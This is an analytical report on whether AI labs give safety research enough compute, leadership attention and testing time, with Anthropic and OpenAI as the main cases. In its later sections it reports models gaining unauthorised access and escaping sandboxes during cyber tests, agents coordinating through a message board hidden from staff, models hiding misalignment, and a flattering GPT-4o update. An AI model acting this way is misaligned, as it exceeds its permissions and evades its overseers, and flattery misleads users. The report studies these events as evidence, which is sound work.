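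Even a company as rich as Anthropic can't easily add safety compute without taking it from something else. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so the immediate limit is chips rather than money. Strauss and O'Reilly report in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026) that the company typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead. When it needed more in the third quarter, it spent $5 billion on short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Compute costs rose 77% that quarter while revenue rose 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. A safety team that asks for chips in such a quarter is competing for them when they are most expensive.

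Strauss and O'Reilly also criticise the filing for leaving out how much of the contracted capacity has arrived or is in use. Their concern is for investors, but the omission matters here too, because if some of the chips Anthropic pays for stand idle, a share of spending is not the same as a share of the computing done.

### What others have promised or asked for

Several shares appear in public arguments about safety spending, and each has a different denominator.

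| Figure | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety research, one week of July 2026 | About 6% | Compute for AI research and development |
| The same, AI-based work only | About 12% | Compute for AI-based research and development |
| Anthropic's spending outside paying customers, first half of 2026 | At least 73% | Spending on compute |
| Safety research in Gan's reference case | 5% (assumed) | All compute |
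| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, spread over four years |
| Demand by Bengio and colleagues (2024) | At least a third | Budgets for AI research and development |

OpenAI's pledge is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 6%, because the pledge was a share of a fixed stock of compute. OpenAI reportedly never came close to meeting it.

The demand by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues is easier to compare because it also concerns research and development. Anthropic would have to give safety research about five and a half times its July share to reach the third they demand. If the total stayed the same, compute for everything else would fall from 94% to 67% of the total, a cut of 29%.

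The actual gap is probably smaller than the one between 6% and 33%. Bengio and colleagues called for a third of budgets to go to safety and ethical use together, which is a broader category than Anthropic's. Budgets also include salaries, so safety research that needs many people and few chips would take a larger share of a budget than of compute. Even so, the definitions would have to be very generous to raise 6% to a third.

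Governments have not settled on a number either. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies committed to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment, with independent auditors and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord does not specify how much compute should go to safety research or which other work should give it up.

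### A model of who gives up the compute

In Gan's model, a lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the reference case, which Gan calls full speed, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The model covers the period from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of losing control. Gan took both assumptions from the AI Futures Project and also used them in his model of racing labs.

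Capability F rises at the rate φ(F) × √(xK), where x is the share of compute used for research, K is the lab's total compute, and φ(F) is the productivity of research. K doubles every six months, and φ(F) rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. Because of the square root, halving x slows progress to 71% of its former pace, not 50%. Compute keeps growing, so the period ends only 4.1 months later.

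Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies the danger in any month by e^(−S). If s is the fraction of all compute used for safety research, S grows each month by 0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)]. At the reference share of 5%, half of this growth needs no dedicated compute, because a lab also learns from studying the models it has released. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

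Part of the danger grows with each month the lab spends at a given level of capability, and the rest grows with each step up to a higher level. Slowing down exposes the lab to the monthly danger for longer, but gives safety knowledge more time to grow before the next step.

Gan then lets a regulator reduce the value of customers' services by 11.5% over the period. That value grows with the square root of compute, so the reduction allows customers' share of compute to fall from 45% to 35.2% (1 − √(35.2/45) is about 0.115). Safety research's share rises to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If most of the same total reduction comes at the start, the chance of catastrophe falls further, to 51%, with safety research beginning at more than a third of all compute and gradually falling back to 5%.

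Early spending does better for two reasons. Knowledge gained in the first month reduces the danger in every later month, and customers lose less when the lab's total compute is still small. One reading of OpenAI's pledge allows it to leave most of the pledged compute until the fourth year. If that was the plan, it was close to the opposite of what works best in the model.

Whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research depends mainly on whether customers can use the capability research chips after the period ends, when the lab no longer needs them for that research. If they can, finishing late hurts customers a lot, so taking compute from them now does less harm. If they can't, a delay hurts them little, and capability research should give up compute too. The break-even point is where customers could use 63.5% of all compute after the period ends.

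Taking one percentage point of compute from research causes less delay when research already gets most of a lab's compute than when its share is small. Gan finds that above a research share of 64%, capability research should give up as much compute as customers can use. Anthropic's 73% would put it above that threshold, though Gan acknowledges that Anthropic's true research share could be lower, because the 73% includes free users and internal use.

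If Bengio and colleagues' demand is read as a share of compute, the model also gives a rough estimate of the delay it would cause. In the reference case, research and development takes 55% of compute, so a third of that is 18.3%. If all the extra safety compute came from capability research, capability research's share would fall from 50% to 36.7%, and progress would slow by about 14%. By Gan's equations, the 18-month period would then last 19.8 months. A lab that believes it is in a close race may find a 1.8-month delay unacceptable, but it is much shorter than one might expect from a demand for a third of research and development.

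All these results depend on judgments that nobody can test yet. Gan chose the rate of safety learning so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which assumes that safety research works well. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the early-spending plan lowers it to 14%, and the conclusion about who should pay stays the same.

In the model, safety learning also depends on the share of compute devoted to it, not the amount. Five percent produces as much knowledge in the first month as in the last, when the lab has eight times as much compute. This is part of why devoting compute to safety early looks good in the model. Doing so would achieve less if the hardest alignment experiments need very large models, which may be the case given Anthropic's failed transfer to a production model.

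The assumption that danger ends with the period matters even more. Gan also tested a fixed plan with the same budget, for a regulator who has to commit before knowing how safety research works. When danger continues after the period, the chance of catastrophe under that plan is above 99%. The model also leaves out rivals' reactions and the lab's own motives, so it describes what a regulator should want. A lab left to itself has weaker incentives because it bears only part of the loss.

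### Checking a lab's figures

Anyone who wants to regulate these shares needs to know that the published numbers are right. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a procedure with four steps:

1. The lab logs every job on its chips, with the hours used, the person or account responsible, the type of chip, and details such as the model and the data.
2. AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into capability work and other work. The lab converts different chips into a common unit and estimates how many stood idle.
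3. The lab publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

The plan's random sample is a clever way to detect mislabelling. If 10% of the compute labelled as non-capability work were really capability research, 30 random draws would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If 2% were, the chance would be about 45%. These odds hold only if the auditor can recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

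Sorting compute into capability and safety is hard because much research serves both. Dean and Larsen count any compute with a positive effect on capability as capability compute, even when the work also improves safety, and they admit that the definition has no sharp boundary. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a rule that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that still works when companies relabel their projects. The simplest such rule would treat everything a lab does as capability work, but they reject it because labs could then use none of their remaining compute on safety. They accept that some harmless work will be counted as capability work, because they consider it worse to miss real capability work.

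Anthropic also left mixed work out of its safety figure. That makes sense for a slowdown, where the danger is that a lab hides capability research, but it is less fair as a measure of a lab's concern for safety. Under such a rule, the alignment researchers who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably have counted as capability staff, because their method made chatbots far more useful.

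Dean and Larsen consider their basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. A lab could run capability research on chips outside the reported total, or describe it as something else. They argue that additional checks could keep the error at around 6% even under heavy pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, it is accurate enough to confirm that capability research has fallen from two thirds of the total to a fifth, the kind of change they have in mind. It would be useless for measuring safety research, because the possible error would be larger than Anthropic's entire safety share.

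Publishing the share of compute that goes to safety could also change how labs use that compute. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, it would let outsiders measure a task they could not measure before. A lab required to reach 15% could run its safety experiments on needlessly large models, which would raise the reported figure but might teach researchers nothing more. A minimum share would still be useful if it gave a safety team a claim on chips that executives could not refuse, which Superalignment lacked.

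### What the labs publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It classes 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The companies produced 383 of these and the universities produced 795.

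Their table lists 2,157 company papers and 6,104 university papers on generative AI. These counts fit the total of 9,439 only if they exclude the safety papers, so safety made up about 15% of the companies' output (383 of 2,540) and 12% of the universities'. The company share is more than twice safety's 6% share of Anthropic's research compute. The figures cover different firms and years, but one would expect a difference in that direction if safety research needs many people and few chips.

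Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and that universities had come to do almost all the research on bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with problems after release that the researchers regard as high-stakes, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, invented facts and copyright.

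Strauss and colleagues use "alignment" for the methods that shape a model after its initial training, including human feedback. Most of that work goes into the next product. A paper on making a chatbot follow instructions counts as alignment in their data, whether or not it would help to control a far more capable system. Their findings therefore do not necessarily contradict the theories of neglect, which predict that distant problems get less attention than present ones.

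Companies' choices about what to publish also distort the count. As Strauss and colleagues point out, a company that studies how its chatbot misleads patients has good legal and commercial reasons to keep the results to itself. A paper on a hypothetical future model carries less risk and may attract recruits. The 4% is better evidence of what companies let outsiders see, and it probably understates what they know about current harms, because they have the best data on how people use their products.

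The method has some weaknesses. OpenAI's o3-mini model helped classify papers as safety-related, and the researchers identified high-stakes topics by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. They did not collect papers from Meta's own website. Many papers had authors at several institutions, and splitting the credit among them shrinks the sample by about two fifths.

The count also stops in March 2025. Since then Claude has begun to do research, so a lab can produce more papers without hiring anyone or changing its priorities. This is making paper counts a poor measure of effort, and they were never a good measure of progress on safety.

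### How many people work on safety

The best recent total for a single lab is about 200 people at OpenAI, from the report on Kolter's testimony. That figure covers work on both current products and future systems. If OpenAI had 5,000 employees, roughly Anthropic's size, 200 would be 4% of them.

The 2024 estimates for long-horizon work alone are much smaller, at about 16 to 30 people. Most of the difference between these and 200 probably comes from the larger figure's wider definition rather than from growth.

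Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI does more of the research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, chat messages and other documents, and had Claude investigate how staff and AI carried them out. A separate copy of Claude then graded the degree of automation. Using Claude to measure its own share of the work is likely to introduce some error, but grading mistakes would not easily explain such a large increase.

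A safety team of 25 people with many AI agents may do more than a team of 100 without them, and the number of agents it can run depends on its compute. The share of compute that safety teams get therefore matters more than it did in 2023, when a team short of chips could still think and write. This also weakens the argument that safety research needs little compute.

People are scarcest for checking the AI's work. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and that roughly 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, go to human reviewers. Most of the flagged records are presumably harmless, and software may settle them correctly. But people see only the cases the software passes on, so a mistake in its ranking could hide a serious incident from everyone.

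### OpenAI's move towards ChatGPT

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved compute and staff from long-term research to ChatGPT. The article drew on interviews with current and former employees, some of whom linked the change to the departure of senior researchers. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term research still used most of the company's compute.

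Estimates that Gan cites partly support the employees. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Chen's statement is compatible with the second figure only if nearly all research and development counts as long-term, including the training of the next model for ChatGPT, which many researchers would not call long-term.

A falling share can still mean more compute. If OpenAI's total had doubled between the two years, a share that fell from three quarters to half would still have provided a third more compute. A research group could have more chips than before and still lose every dispute with the ChatGPT team over the additional ones.

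The researchers who lost out worked on exploratory projects, many of them meant to make future models more capable. The refusals that Superalignment met two years earlier may therefore have reflected impatience with any work that would not help the next release as much as a lack of interest in safety. March's account of exploitation predicts this impatience. Exploratory capability research has a better chance of recovering than safety research, however, because executives who saw what the reasoning models earned have a commercial reason to fund the next such project.

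Anthropic's accounts point in the other direction. Paying customers used at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. In the filing, Anthropic describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab" and says that demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply. Gan infers that Anthropic sells less compute than customers would buy because it values using a chip for research above the revenue that chip could earn. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that AI that improves itself is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

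Anthropic has therefore protected long-horizon research from customer demand more successfully than OpenAI seems to have. Even so, in the week Anthropic measured, it used about 94% of that research compute for work it did not count as safety.

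## Leadership attention: oversight, public statements and insiders' accounts

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes enough figures to show how it divides its chips over a whole year. Other evidence comes from the leaders who make those decisions. They choose which teams to supervise themselves, publish essays, sign share filings and occasionally give up money for a principle. Employees also describe what happens inside the companies, usually after resigning. All of these sources are biased, though not always in the same direction.

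### From the chief executive to a vice president

In May 2024, weeks after OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, Sam Altman said he would lead a new Safety and Security Committee to advise on critical safety decisions across the company (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). He had left the committee by September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). His departure made it more independent, since a committee led by the chief executive could hardly check him.

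Altman directly oversaw the safety and security teams until March 2026, when he told staff he was handing that oversight over to focus on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale", according to The Information. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, took over safety, and Greg Brockman, the president, took over security, according to *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* on Intelligibberish, a minor site that cites The Information. That account fits what happened in July, when OpenAI merged safety and research and Mia Glaese took charge of both, reporting to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

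These changes moved disputes between safety staff and model builders further down the company. Before March, the safety teams could take a disagreement straight to the chief executive. From March they had to take it to the executive in charge of research, and from July to a vice president below him. The change was less abrupt than it looks, because an earlier reshuffle had already given Chen the job of pushing the frontier "in capability and safety", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update*.

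Delegation can be good for a team. Chen sees new models early and understands them, while a chief executive who is raising money for data centres may have only minutes for an alignment problem. Altman may also have kept the jobs that only he could do and handed over those he thought others would do well. But Ocasio argues that decisions follow from what leaders have in front of them, and OpenAI's most powerful executive now dealt with construction and finance every day, and with safety only when someone brought it to him.

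In August, when OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model, Altman said publicly that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", Axios reported. He also told a journalist that unreleased models showed various degrees of misalignment. A chief executive who doesn't supervise safety can still respond to an alarming model, but funding work on a danger before any model shows it is a harder test.

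On the same day in March, Altman also told staff that OpenAI would wind down Sora, its video app, which employees had described as a drag on the company's computing resources. Disney then abandoned a planned $1 billion investment tied to Sora, according to The Information. OpenAI's leaders were therefore willing to close a product and lose a large investment to free chips, but they had made no comparable sacrifice when Superalignment asked for compute.

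### What the 2023 crisis showed about authority

The nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. Ilya Sutskever told him on a video call. In its public statement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no details. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, heard one minute before the public, and other investors got no warning, according to *Sam Altman* (2026). The crisis lasted five days and ended with Altman back in his job.

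The board had authority over Altman but not over the people it needed to run the company without him. Employees could leave, and Microsoft could offer money and computing power to whoever it liked. The board had also given neither group a reason to accept its decision. The result might have been different if the board had published evidence on the first day, so a board may still be able to remove a popular chief executive. But the episode suggests that it would need allies among the staff and a convincing public case as well as a vote.

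The OpenAI board's stated complaint was about honesty, although people often describe the crisis as a battle between safety and commerce. The crisis is better evidence about who held power at the company than about how much its leaders cared about future dangers.

OpenAI's charter had a "merge and assist" clause, under which the company would stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely and help it instead. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made the clause his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger, according to Tech Brew's summary of New Yorker reporting. The account relies on notes by Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's main competitor. Notes are still better evidence than memories, and other people could confirm a veto written into a contract.

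Fortune (2025) reports harsher complaints that Dario and Daniela Amodei made about Altman after leaving OpenAI, including that he used "gaslighting" on those around him. These depend much more on the judgement of people who had fallen out with him.

OpenAI's nonprofit chooses the directors of the business and can now require the business to reduce a risk, through the Safety and Security Committee, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the restructuring. But Tech Brew notes that the New Yorker found that Altman's allies had filled the board that can dismiss him, and that an independent investigation of the 2023 allegations had produced no written report. Without a report, a future director cannot learn what the old board thought it had found. Any director who considers removing Altman also knows that most of the directors who voted to remove him in 2023 left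 the board when he returned.

### Catastrophe as a risk to the business

Anthropic's share filing is a different kind of evidence, because its leaders had to describe danger to potential investors. The risk section fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It runs to 69,800 words, about four and a half times the length of Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

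The length of a company's risk factors is weak evidence of how much attention its leaders give those risks. Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect the company from lawsuits, and they have reason to list every risk because investors can hardly complain about one disclosed before they bought shares.

The filing also describes harm to the public in terms of harm to the company. Anthropic warns that its models may develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could increase "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" and damage its business. Filings of this kind have to frame risks this way, so readers can't tell from it how much the founders care about losses that shareholders would not bear.

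Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz, who read it closely, thought that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and was trying to sound like a normal company. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a long list of dangers can contain little about the worst one. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is much more alarming than the filing's wording.

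The specific admissions are more useful than the general warnings, because a company that markets itself as careful has a reason to leave them out. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

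Anthropic also told investors that its models do a growing share of its safety research, that a misaligned model could undermine that research, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at hiding their behaviour. The method it hopes will solve the long-horizon safety problem could therefore fail without anyone noticing.

Anthropic also conceded that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which supports Trout's argument that no lab could pay for the worst harm it might cause.

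Anthropic warned of what could happen if "we fail to direct our compute effectively across our workloads". The consequences Ortutay quotes are uncompetitive models and badly served customers. They do not include too little safety research, which would be another result of dividing compute badly and the most serious one for the public.

### A tenth of the shares and half the votes

A single special share gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, enough to outvote all other shareholders. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies about 17 billion shares in total. The founders therefore own roughly 10% of the company.

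Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of his or her stake, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes. The pledge also weakens the founders' personal interest in a high share price, but the price still determines how much they can give.

This arrangement should protect Anthropic's leaders from much of the pressure that Graham and colleagues found among financial executives, who said they would cut research to meet a quarterly target. But Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, and to get the cash it has to please customers and lenders, no matter who holds the votes.

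The founders could also lose control when it might matter most. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to use the special share, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's shares, so outside investors would decide. The founders are most likely to split over difficult questions, such as whether to replace a director who wants to slow down. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days.

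Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, has no expiry date, so its influence should grow as founders leave. Four of its five seats are filled, by Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees should be expert, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety one.

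He has a point, although the trustees may not need to be alignment researchers. Their main power is choosing directors, and experience of difficult institutions helps with that. That experience would help less if the directors had to judge whether a safety team was right to want a year's delay. The trust could also fail in the same way as OpenAI's old board. It could elect directors who dismiss a founder, but those directors would need the staff to stay, and the founders could appeal to employees who own shares.

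### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei addresses his essays to politicians, rivals and the public, so he can say more in them than in a prospectus. In September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sets out a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the speed of development. The United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

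In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself without people, and a slower pace at the frontier.

Amodei's case for having a safety-minded company at the frontier depends on competition for staff. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice, which is how the "race to the top" works. He admits that the method works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

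The mechanism is plausible, but it favors practices that job candidates can see. A recruit can tell a rival lab that she chose Anthropic for its embedded evaluators, but she is unlikely to know what share of compute Anthropic's alignment researchers received last spring, so she cannot press other labs to match it.

Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". But this promise would not require him to stop if his company fell further behind in learning how to build AI safely, as long as he still believed it was possible.

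Eggers and Kaplan compared chief executives' letters with what their companies later did, and readers can judge these essays the same way. Anthropic has brought in embedded evaluators without waiting for competitors. In November Amodei said the company had taken first steps towards following the rest of his framework voluntarily. But evaluators observe the work without slowing it. Calling for everyone to slow down requires little of a company until the others agree, and after reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development by itself.

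Anthropic has held to some of its principles even when doing so harmed the company. It refused to let the American government use its models for any lawful purpose, a term that would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeal panel upheld the designation in September, according to Nolan. The refusal is much stronger evidence of the company's priorities than an essay, but it shows concern about how governments use current models. A lab could hold firm on that and still neglect the control of future ones.

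*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, relays the charge that Anthropic opposed independent regulators and whistleblower protections while presenting itself as a supporter of strict oversight. It also accuses the company of quietly dropping safety commitments, such as a promise to define the next level of precautions before training a model that needs the current one. Lobbying and policy changes are worth checking because they show what a company wants when fewer people are watching. But the post goes too far in concluding that Anthropic's real mission is commercial, since a company can sincerely fear a disaster and still dislike rules that bind it.

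### People who leave

The best-known resignation of 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on the early training of models, not on a safety team. In September he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon did not call the safety work fake but said it could not withstand the pressure to race. He also said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped.

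Coxon had little reason to talk about doom to make Anthropic's products sound powerful, as sceptics suspect labs of doing. He told *Scoop* that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, though he still owns shares in OpenAI (Mills, 2026). He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but that he expected it to happen because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His resignation is therefore good evidence of how the race looks from inside, though he doesn't claim to have witnessed the neglect he fears.

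Neither company immediately replied to the Associated Press about Coxon. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". When Nolan later asked about its culture, a spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision of AI systems with safety and people at the centre. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps run an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told her that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Adler knows the field well, but the researchers he knows are not a representative sample of it.

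OpenAI's departures in 2026 are harder to interpret. Besides Johannes Heidecke and Joshua Achiam, the company lost Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, after less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, according to Axios. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some work in August.

But people were leaving other parts of OpenAI too. TNW reported that its product chief, the head of Sora and a senior technology executive all left on the same day in April. The chief of applications stepped down in July for medical reasons. These departures make the loss of safety staff look less damning. Losing safety staff may still have done more harm, since a lab can recruit a product manager from almost any software company.

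The number of public resignations also doesn't show how many employees are worried. Suppose 20 people at a hypothetical lab of 1,000 resign in protest and post about it. They might be the only employees who were alarmed, or 100 might have been alarmed and 80 stayed because they needed the salary, liked their colleagues or hoped to improve things from inside. The public would see the same 20 posts in either case. People who write such posts are also likely to be more alarmed, or more confident, than those who resign quietly.

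### People who stay

Current employees have reasons to keep quiet. Many own shares, and until 2024 OpenAI's exit terms put its employees' shares at risk. Some have also signed confidentiality agreements. An employee who thinks a safety team is short of compute may raise the matter with a manager and never mention it in public.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but added that there was still no plan for aligning superintelligence and no clear sign that one was on the way, according to Stanciuc.

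The head of a research group has some incentive to describe his problem as unsolved, because unsolved problems attract staff and chips. But Hubinger was contradicting the image his employer promotes, weeks before it filed to go public. To its credit, Anthropic let him do so. His statement is compatible with Amodei's belief that people can build AI safely, but an investor or voter who read only Amodei's essays would come away more optimistic.

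Groups of employees can speak with less risk than individuals, and those who ask the whole industry to slow down don't have to accuse their own managers. In July 2026 more than 1,000 staff of frontier labs signed a letter about the pace of development, and Axios observed that by August all the frontier companies had settled on the word "pacing". The signatories did not have to resign, so they probably represent ordinary employees better than people like Coxon do. But they chose to sign, and even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, which has more than 5,000 employees, they would have made up only about a fifth of its staff. The rest might have disagreed or not wanted to put their names to the letter.

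Testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI carries more weight in one respect, because lying under oath is a crime. But Rosie Campbell and Zico Kolter's testimony about the teams OpenAI closed concerns the staff and subject matter of safety work more than its compute. Lawyers also choose questions that help their client win.

An anonymous survey of randomly chosen staff would avoid many of these problems. A lab could ask whether safety researchers get the compute they request, whether anyone has been pressured to shorten a test, and whether managers want to hear bad news. At Texas City, BP's consultants heard about the neglect of process safety by questioning workers, which the injury rate did not reveal.

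## Release decisions: what labs did when safety work and launch dates conflicted

Some people who tested OpenAI's models have told reporters that launch dates cut their work short. Conflicts like these are the best evidence of a lab's priorities, because its leaders have to choose between finishing the tests and launching on time. At other times, a lab can fund its safety teams and still meet its launch dates, whatever its leaders care about most. Outsiders learn about only some of these conflicts, because they rely on leaks and on what companies choose to announce.

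### Shorter tests before a launch

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks in GPT-4o, then its new flagship model, into one week that May. Staff said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers sometimes had only days with a new OpenAI model, down from about six months with GPT-4 before its 2023 release. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. The Decoder noted that OpenAI released a new version of its safety framework shortly after these reports.

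In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says that advances in reasoning let it improve its models without as much new training, so it releases them more often and needs tests that can keep up. It runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and adds slower "deep dives", such as work with outside experts, when it wants more evidence.

Automated tests work best on dangers that testers already know to look for. Suppose a tester has a 5% chance each week of finding an unfamiliar one. Over 26 weeks, that chance rises to 74%. Ten testers working independently for one week would have a 40% chance between them, so adding people can make up for some of the time lost when a lab shortens testing. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

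### A flattering update and the lawsuits

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Users soon found that ChatGPT praised almost anything they told it, including plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the mistake in a post on 2 May. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched because of the good results.

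Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of mistake. Managers could measure how much users liked the new version, while the testers had only an uneasy feeling, which is a weak argument for postponing a launch when every measurement looks good. OpenAI did not blame a deadline, so the schedule may have mattered less here than in May 2024.

OpenAI's safety framework would not have stopped the update, because it covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that encourages one person's delusions can badly hurt that person and stay far below that threshold. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the April 2025 version also stopped tracking persuasion, the use of AI to manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI now deals with that risk through its rules for how models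 behave and how customers may use them.

Complaints about flattery reached OpenAI within days, but legal consequences for this sort of harm take much longer. Tech Policy Press reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

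The complaints give only one side's account, and they concern what ChatGPT did more than how long anyone tested it. They still matter to the next launch decision, because a product manager who wants to shorten a test for young users now has to consider lawyers for nine states. That gives safety staff a better argument than they had in 2024.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the agents had worked together for months beforehand by leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three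 weeks.

Before the break-in, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. Afterward, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers then reviewed the jobs one by one and decided which could safely resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for cyberattack for Astra, an unreleased model. Staff had reached this conclusion the night before, based on new results. A model is rated Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident.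 OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

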